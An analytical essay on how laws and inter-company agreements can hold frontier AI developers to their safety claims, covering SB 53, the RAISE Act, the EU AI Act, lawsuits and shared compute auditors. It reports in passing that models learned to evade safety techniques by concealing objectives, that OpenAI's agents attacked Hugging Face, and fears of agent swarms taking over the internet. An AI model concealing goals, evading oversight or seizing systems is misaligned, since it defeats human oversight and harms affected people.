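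If a company sells 100 million shares at $100 each, and the price falls to $95 when investors learn that a safety claim was false, those investors lose $500 million. If the price does not move, they have almost nothing to recover, however much the claim mattered to everyone else. Some investors might be pleased to learn that a company was spending less on safety than it had said.

California wrote SB 53 specifically for frontier AI. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including weight security. Each company chooses its own protections but must follow the framework it writes. It may withhold trade secrets and security details from the published version if it keeps the full text for five years, so the attorney general could later compare the company's conduct with the unpublished rules.

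SB 53 does not penalise a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it makes no such exception for a company that fails to follow its own framework. A company could therefore owe a penalty for breaking its framework even if it honestly believed it was following it.

The law is weaker on theft. SB 53 requires a company to report stolen weights to California as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, added the good-faith exception, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million, about what OpenAI is expected to spend on compute every ten minutes in 2026.

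New York legislators reduced the RAISE Act's maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of SB 53, including its narrow definition of a reportable theft. But it requires companies to describe their practices "in detail" and to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates a regulator. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write and enforce rules.

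Both state laws could be short-lived. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. Congress could override the state laws or a court could strike them down, though the order itself cannot repeal them.

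The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws by requiring some safety measures directly, including adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model, and the public sees at most a summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

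The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act or for giving misleading information in response to a Commission request, but breaking the code is not an offence in itself. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The Commission has been able to fine these companies only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to use this power.

### Three sentences compared

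It is very hard to punish a company for saying "We take security seriously", because it is unclear what would make the statement false. A company could say it with mediocre defences, or even just after losing its weights to a spy. American courts call such praise "puffery" and generally assume that no reasonable buyer or investor relies on it. But the statement might mislead people about a definite fact if, for example, the head of security had warned the chief executive that morning that anyone in the office could copy the weights.

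Florida accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public by presenting a dedication to safety as a core part of its mission. The case is testing how far the law applies to general statements like this. If the courts accept Florida's argument, companies will have to be more careful about praising their own safety in general terms.

"We will give safety 20 percent of our compute by 2027" is a promise about the future. Under deception law, a statement must have been misleading when the company made it, and breaking a promise later does not prove that it was. An accuser would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or had no reasonable basis for making it. Mira Murati's reported remark that OpenAI's pledge had never been realistic would be useful evidence, but a court would still need to know what OpenAI's leaders believed in July 2023.

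US law also protects many company forecasts from investor lawsuits if the company warned of what could prevent them from coming true. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, but judges have developed a similar one that can apply to them.

SB 53 makes such a promise much easier to enforce if the company puts it in its framework. The attorney general would then need to show only that the deadline had passed and the company had given less than it promised. The company could avoid enforcement by removing the promise before the deadline. It has 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons, so the public could rely for up to a month on a promise the company had already dropped. The deadline would also be unclear, since "by 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends.

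"Last quarter safety received 6 percent of our compute" describes a past fact, much like the weekly figure that Anthropic published in September. Internal records can show whether the statement was true when the company published it. If they show 3 percent, an accuser doesn't need to know what executives were planning. The company could still dispute what counts as safety and as total compute, unless it had published its definitions with the number.

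| Sentence | Consumer protection law | Securities law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We take security seriously" | Usually too vague | Usually too vague | Usually too vague |
| "We will give safety 20 percent of our compute by 2027" | Deceptive if the company never meant it or had no basis for it | Similar, with extra protection for forecasts | If it is in the framework, missing the target is enough |
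| "Last quarter safety received 6 percent of our compute" | Deceptive if false and important to consumers | Unlawful if false and important to investors, usually with proof of intent outside a prospectus | Unlawful if materially false, unless reasonable and in good faith |

SB 53 fits the last sentence best because it covers statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, even if no customer or investor lost money. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first include their compute reports in their SB 53 frameworks, then move them as soon as possible to documents where false figures carry more serious liability, such as financial disclosures.

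### Complaints so far

The first prominent test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Altman had said this was the first model to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, that level required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

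OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

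Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Publishing its interpretation helps OpenAI defend against a charge of deception, because readers of the safety report could see which rule the company was applying. It helps much less against a charge that OpenAI did not follow the framework as written. A judge would have to decide what the old wording required, and OpenAI would have a good chance of winning if the judge also found that wording ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed.

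The Midas Project could make its case from public documents because OpenAI had published the framework and the model's risk level. It could not have used public documents to show that OpenAI broke a rule about who may access the model weights. The attorney general would probably need a tip from an employee before demanding the company's records, and SB 53 protects such employees in some cases.

Florida could obtain such records through its lawsuit against OpenAI. The state accuses the company of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. It alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week when the model needed months of testing, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Florida relies heavily on press reports for its claims about OpenAI's internal conduct. But if the case goes forward, the state can demand OpenAI's test schedules and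 question the staff under oath.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have another source of authority over OpenAI, because a charity controls it. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they warned the board that the company had to do better on safety. According to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025), California's attorney general said OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. An attorney general who relies on that duty does not have to find a false statement, but most AI companies are not controlled by a charity.

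### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company can avoid liability by keeping its promises, but also by making fewer of them or wording them so loosely that nobody can prove a breach. Critics of these laws can point to some evidence that companies are doing this.

Anthropic disclosed much more about dangers than about promises in its S-1. The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such warnings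 are useful to the public, but they also protect Anthropic, because investors who have read them will struggle to argue that it hid the danger.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the filing still plays down the danger and understates Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company seeking investors has reason to sound less willing to sacrifice profit, and fear of liability is another reason to promise little.

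Changes to safety frameworks are harder to interpret. Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing suggests that legal risk may have made the company cautious, but Anthropic cited competition. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a personal blog post, suggests that money mattered more, and notes that Anthropic later raised capital at a higher valuation than OpenAI's and filed to go public. No public evidence shows how much SB 53 influenced the decision.

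Anthropic and OpenAI also separate their legal duties from their voluntary promises. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, alongside its older scaling policy. OpenAI splits its two frameworks in much the same way. If SB 53's duty to comply applies only to the document written for the law, a company can keep its most demanding promises in the other one, where breaking them is less risky. This could weaken the law considerably. But it might also let a cautious company keep an ambitious promise that its lawyers would otherwise delete, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents.

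Openness can create legal risk even when everything a company says is true. Anthropic told investors that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to subject it to closer scrutiny than "less transparent competitors", in a passage quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as penalized for honesty, but the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI shows how disclosure can lead to scrutiny. The group would have had much less basis for a complaint against a company that had never published a risk level for its model.

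Fewer promises are not always a loss. A researcher deciding in 2023 whether to stay at OpenAI would have been better off with an accurate promise of 2 percent of the company's compute than a 20 percent pledge it did not mean to keep. The loss is greater when legal risk discourages a promise that the company would probably have kept, or that would have made it hesitate at a dangerous moment. Anthropic's old promise to pause may have been one of these.

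Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring every large company to answer the same questions. SB 53 does this to some extent, since a company cannot leave weight security out of its framework. But the law sets no minimum standard for the answer, and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said it basically lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A stricter law could require each company to publish the share of its compute used for safety every quarter, under one definition. A company that used very little for safety could then no longer avoid liability by omitting the number.

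## What rival companies can agree on without seeing inside each other

Lawmakers have so far left AI companies to write most of their own safety rules, so a company that wants its rivals to be more careful has to get them to agree. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries adopt common safety standards and limit how fast they improve their models. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. But if the agreement covered model weights, compute or research methods, each company would have to comply without seeing whether the others did.

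### Why uncheckable terms might be worthless

A sceptic could argue against including such terms at all:

1. Each company gains by secretly breaking the term.
2. The other companies will not find out.
3. Nothing else holds a company to its word.
4. So no company should rely on the others to keep the term.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. The comparison fits many promises of research restraint. A company that secretly uses a forbidden method gains most when its rivals are honest, because it pulls ahead of them. A company that moves chips from safety research to its next model also gains, but risks releasing a model that causes an expensive scandal. A company that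 cheats on weight security may hurt itself most, because thieves could take its most valuable product.

Rivals also have a slightly better chance than the public of finding out whether a promise was kept, because they hire each other's staff. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who changes jobs may well know whether their old employer's safety team was short of chips, but they are much less likely to know how the company protected its weights or whether a few colleagues ran a forbidden experiment.

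Even a company that doubts its rivals can sensibly rely on their promises if it would lose little when they break them. A company that gives 5 percent of its compute to safety while a rival gives nothing falls slightly behind, but one that stops training while a rival carries on could lose its business.

### A simple model of compliance

A company that weighs gains against losses will keep a promise when the value of keeping it exceeds what the company would save by breaking it. That value is the promised measure's own benefit to the company, plus the chance of being caught breaking the promise multiplied by the loss if caught.

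Suppose a company saves 10 by skipping a measure it agreed to and loses 50 if caught. If the measure doesn't otherwise benefit the company, it will comply only if the chance of detection is above 20 percent. If the measure is itself worth 8 to the company, skipping it leaves the company only 2 better off, so any chance above 4 percent is enough.

The loss from getting caught matters as much as the chance of detection. If that loss is only 5, perhaps a bad week in the press, even certain detection will not stop a company from skipping a measure to save 10, unless the measure is worth more than 5 to it. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, because supervisors have an effect only when serious government penalties back them up. If the penalty were 500, a 2 percent chance of detection would deter a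 saving of 10. This is why the AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies divide their compute, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties.

The figures below are invented, but they show how the incentives differ between promises. Getting caught costs 50 in every case.

| Promise | Saved by a breach | Own benefit of complying | Chance of detection needed |
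|---|---|---|---|
| Protect weights against criminals | 10 | 12 | None |
| Protect weights against a foreign state | 30 | 15 | 30% |
| Give safety a minimum share of compute | 10 | 3 | 14% |
| Avoid a promising research method | 30 | 0 | 60% |

A company may keep a promise to protect its weights from criminals even without inspection, because it wants that protection anyway. It could still break the promise through carelessness, which better incentives do not fix.

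However, when a company decides how much to spend on protecting its weights, it counts only its own losses from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the company 100 and everyone else 1,000, and a security measure would make theft 5 percentage points less likely. The measure is worth 5 to the company and 50 to everyone else. The company would pay 4 for it but not 10, even though it is worth 55 to society as a whole. A company is most likely to skimp on defences against foreign intelligence services, so rivals should be much more sceptical of a promise to have them.

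A company benefits from safety compute mostly when the research improves its current products. It therefore has good reason to fund work that prevents embarrassing chatbot output, and much less reason to fund research on models that do not exist yet. An agreement that set a minimum for "safety" in general would have the same loophole as OpenAI's reworded pledge.

Companies usually have the least incentive to keep promises of research restraint, because they give up something useful and get little back unless their rivals do the same. A promise not to train models on their own written reasoning is a partial exception, because a company that breaks it may lose a way to catch its own AI agents misbehaving.

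### Staff, leaders and future dealings

A company's employees can also help hold it to its word, which the sceptic overlooks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. People who feel strongly enough to sign may also be willing to resign or talk if their employer breaks its word.

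Resignations would hurt the company even if its rivals never learned the reason. If a breach saved 10 but lost the company researchers worth 6, the gain would be only 4, and the company would comply if the chance of detection exceeded 8 percent. The risk of resignations protects a promise about compute better than one about a secret experiment, because more staff would notice the breach. The signatories did not think goodwill was enough. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together.

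Recruitment gives companies another reason to behave well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they fit Anthropic's culture. Recruits also cannot see whether a company keeps its internal promises until they work there, so a promise can attract them even if the company breaks it.

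Some leaders may keep a promise because they believe in it. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common view that coordination is incredibly hard, noting that several of the people leading the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk. In the model, such beliefs add to the benefit of complying. But a leader who thinks their own company is the most careful may also break the promise because they believe the world is safer if their company stays ahead.

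Rivals can't see what a leader believes, so they have to judge by actions. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, and contrasted it with Amodei's call to slow down. The contrast is weak evidence of insincerity, because most of the acceleration METR measured came before the September essay, and Amodei had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone.

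At the end of November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This could cost the company more than publishing an essay would. Anthropic said the delay would last at least six weeks, but outsiders have only the company's word for the original schedule. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. Investors may have approved of the caution or expected the delay to cost little, but one morning's trading is too little evidence to tell which.

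Companies that expect to deal with each other for years have a further reason to keep their word. If cooperation is worth 5 a year to a company and would last ten years, the company loses 50 when cooperation ends. If it expects the race to be over in two years, it loses only 10. A breach that saves 10 would then break even, even if detection is certain. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, reports that the idea of breakaway AI progress in 2027 has recently become more popular and credible. The more companies believe this, the less they can rely on repeated dealings to keep each other honest.

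### How false suspicion can wreck an agreement

If company leaders believe in an agreement, they may want to keep it as long as their rivals do too. They would then not face a prisoner's dilemma, but each company would still have to be confident enough that the others will keep the agreement.

Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both hold back, compared with an open race, and a company that holds back alone loses 20. Holding back is then worthwhile only if the other company is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. At 80 percent, a company can expect to gain 4 on average. If a false rumour lowers its confidence to 60 percent, it can expect to lose 2, so it may start cheating to avoid falling behind, even though its rival has been honest.

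Rumours that a company has broken the agreement could easily start. A company might release a surprisingly good model because it found a better method or bought more chips, and a rival might conclude that it had cheated. The accused company could not disprove this without opening its records, so honest companies have their own reason to want inspection.

Staff who talk to outsiders make it more likely that rivals will hear of a real breach, but an employee who sees only part of the company may also report one that never happened.

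### Three ways to repair an agreement

Companies can replace a term that outsiders cannot check with one that everyone can, have a shared auditor report whether each complied, or make each company's duty depend on proof from the others.

| Repair | Weight security | Safety compute | Research restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible substitute | Break-in tests that companies announce in advance | Published research, or compute given to outside researchers | A delay before releasing new models |
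| Shared auditor | Checks named defences | Checks a minimum share | Checks for a named method, but struggles with broad goals |
| Proof from the others | Adds little where companies want the defences anyway | Useful once audits are reliable | Most useful, but also the hardest proof to give |

The simplest fix is for rivals to agree on something they can observe in place of what they can't, but a company can comply with such an agreement and still defeat its purpose. For example, if rivals agree to wait before releasing new models, they can keep building more powerful ones in private.

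*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. In one version, a shared auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to pause if any model fails. The other versions rely on public pressure, an agreement among the developers themselves, or a legal requirement.

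A company that refuses to hold back alone can make its promise depend on proof from rivals that they are holding back too. If every company waits for another's proof, though, none will start. To avoid this, they could all comply for a short trial period and continue only if everyone had supplied proof. But a single delayed or mistaken report could then release all of them from the agreement.

Any of these fixes also has to comply with antitrust law, which in the US restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of breaking the law may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. According to Lawfare, a court would treat a coordinated pause as automatically illegal if it saw the pause as a restriction on output, but the risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to it. A minimum for safety compute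 is probably easier to defend than a joint halt to training, though it could also reduce output.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before addressing AI safety. Companies can admit outside evaluators without any agreement with their rivals, but a joint limit on how fast they improve their models is much harder to reconcile with the law.

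### A shared auditor for safety compute

Suppose three companies agree that each will devote at least 10 percent of its research and development compute to safety every quarter. They first settle on shared definitions and units. They hire an auditor jointly, so that no company can dismiss it alone.

Each company gives the auditor its compute total and a list of the jobs it wants to count as safety work. The auditor checks the jobs, looks for compute missing from the total, and publishes only whether each company complied.

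| Company | Total research compute | Claimed as safety | Accepted by the auditor | Share | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 units | 12 | 12 | 12% | Complied |
| B | 200 units | 22 | 18 | 9% | Did not comply |
| C | 50 units, with up to 10 more that the auditor cannot rule out | 6 | 6 | 10–12% | Complied |

Company B claimed 11 percent, but the auditor decided that 4 of its 22 units had gone to capabilities work. Company C complied even on the least favourable estimate of its total. Their rivals learn the three results but not how much compute each company has or what its researchers are working on.

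In the earlier example, a breach saved the company 10, compliance was worth 3 to it, and getting caught cost it 50, so the chance of detection had to exceed 14 percent for the company to comply. If the auditor catches 60 percent of breaches, the expected loss from getting caught is 30, and the company would comply unless a breach saved it more than 33.

The auditor will sometimes be wrong. If it had a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing an honest company each quarter, the three companies would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false failure within a year, so the agreement should not collapse after one bad result. Company B could challenge the finding before publication, and if it lost, it could make up the missing 2 units in the next quarter. Only a second failure in a row would free the others from their promises. This adds the third repair to the second while allowing for a mistaken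 result.

A yes-or-no result also doesn't show how narrowly a company passed or whether its research was any good. Not knowing the margin is an acceptable trade-off for confidentiality. Judging the quality of the research requires experts to examine the research itself, and no measure of compute can replace them.

### How the 2026 proposals handle verification

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they are, without halting progress.

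The essay proposes three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has done and Altman said OpenAI would do. Amodei calls this the key step for "verifiability". Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

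Verification is a sensible place to start, but one company's evaluators do not automatically reassure another company. If each company chose its own evaluators, rivals would have to trust all of them and hope they applied the same standard. A single team with access to every company, like the shared auditor in *Coordinated Pausing*, would make the results easier to compare.

In November, Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments and audits and limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones. Companies would at first have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and regulators could extend the wait, according to 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. Amodei said this wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan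 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

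Outsiders cannot check the 14-day promise, because they do not know when Anthropic finishes training a model or what its staff then do with it. An evaluator inside the company could compare the end of training with records of which model worked on which job, but would still have to decide which models advance the frontier and which research aims to improve capabilities. The promise covers the two weeks after training, so it does not clearly stop Anthropic from using an unfinished version earlier. The short wait is only a small burden, so Anthropic has little reason to break the promise, and its rivals have little to fear if it does.

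The AI Futures Project suggests making companies wait much longer, perhaps nine months after a model finishes training, before using it for AI research. Auditors would look at what each model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group would like exceptions for safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies exploited them. Another of its options is to limit the risk each company may create, with several outside assessors working inside the company to estimate that risk. The group considers this the best system in principle, but compliance would become a matter of judgement rather than fact, and companies would press the assessors for lower estimates.

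Leicht divides pacing proposals into limits on resources such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before continuing, and limits on the speed of progress itself. He thinks resource limits would be easy for companies to measure and agree to, but also fairly easy to game. He notes that Mark Zuckerberg suggested Meta might move more compute from research to serving customers, and that cynics might say Meta has less to lose because its research is weaker. If the cynics are right, rivals could believe such a promise from Meta, but OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be less willing to accept the same limit.

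Companies would need a common way to measure progress to enforce a limit on speed. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed perplexity as an industry-wide standard in November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A common measure would prevent some of the arguments over METR's estimates for Anthropic, but an auditor would still need access to unreleased models to run the test.

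Amodei's last step, agreement with authoritarian governments, would be the hardest to verify. He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, and a limit on AI self-improvement would be much harder. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart found that most methods for verifying international AI agreements needed years of development. They thought physical inspections of data centres could often replace the missing technology, if governments were willing to let inspectors in.
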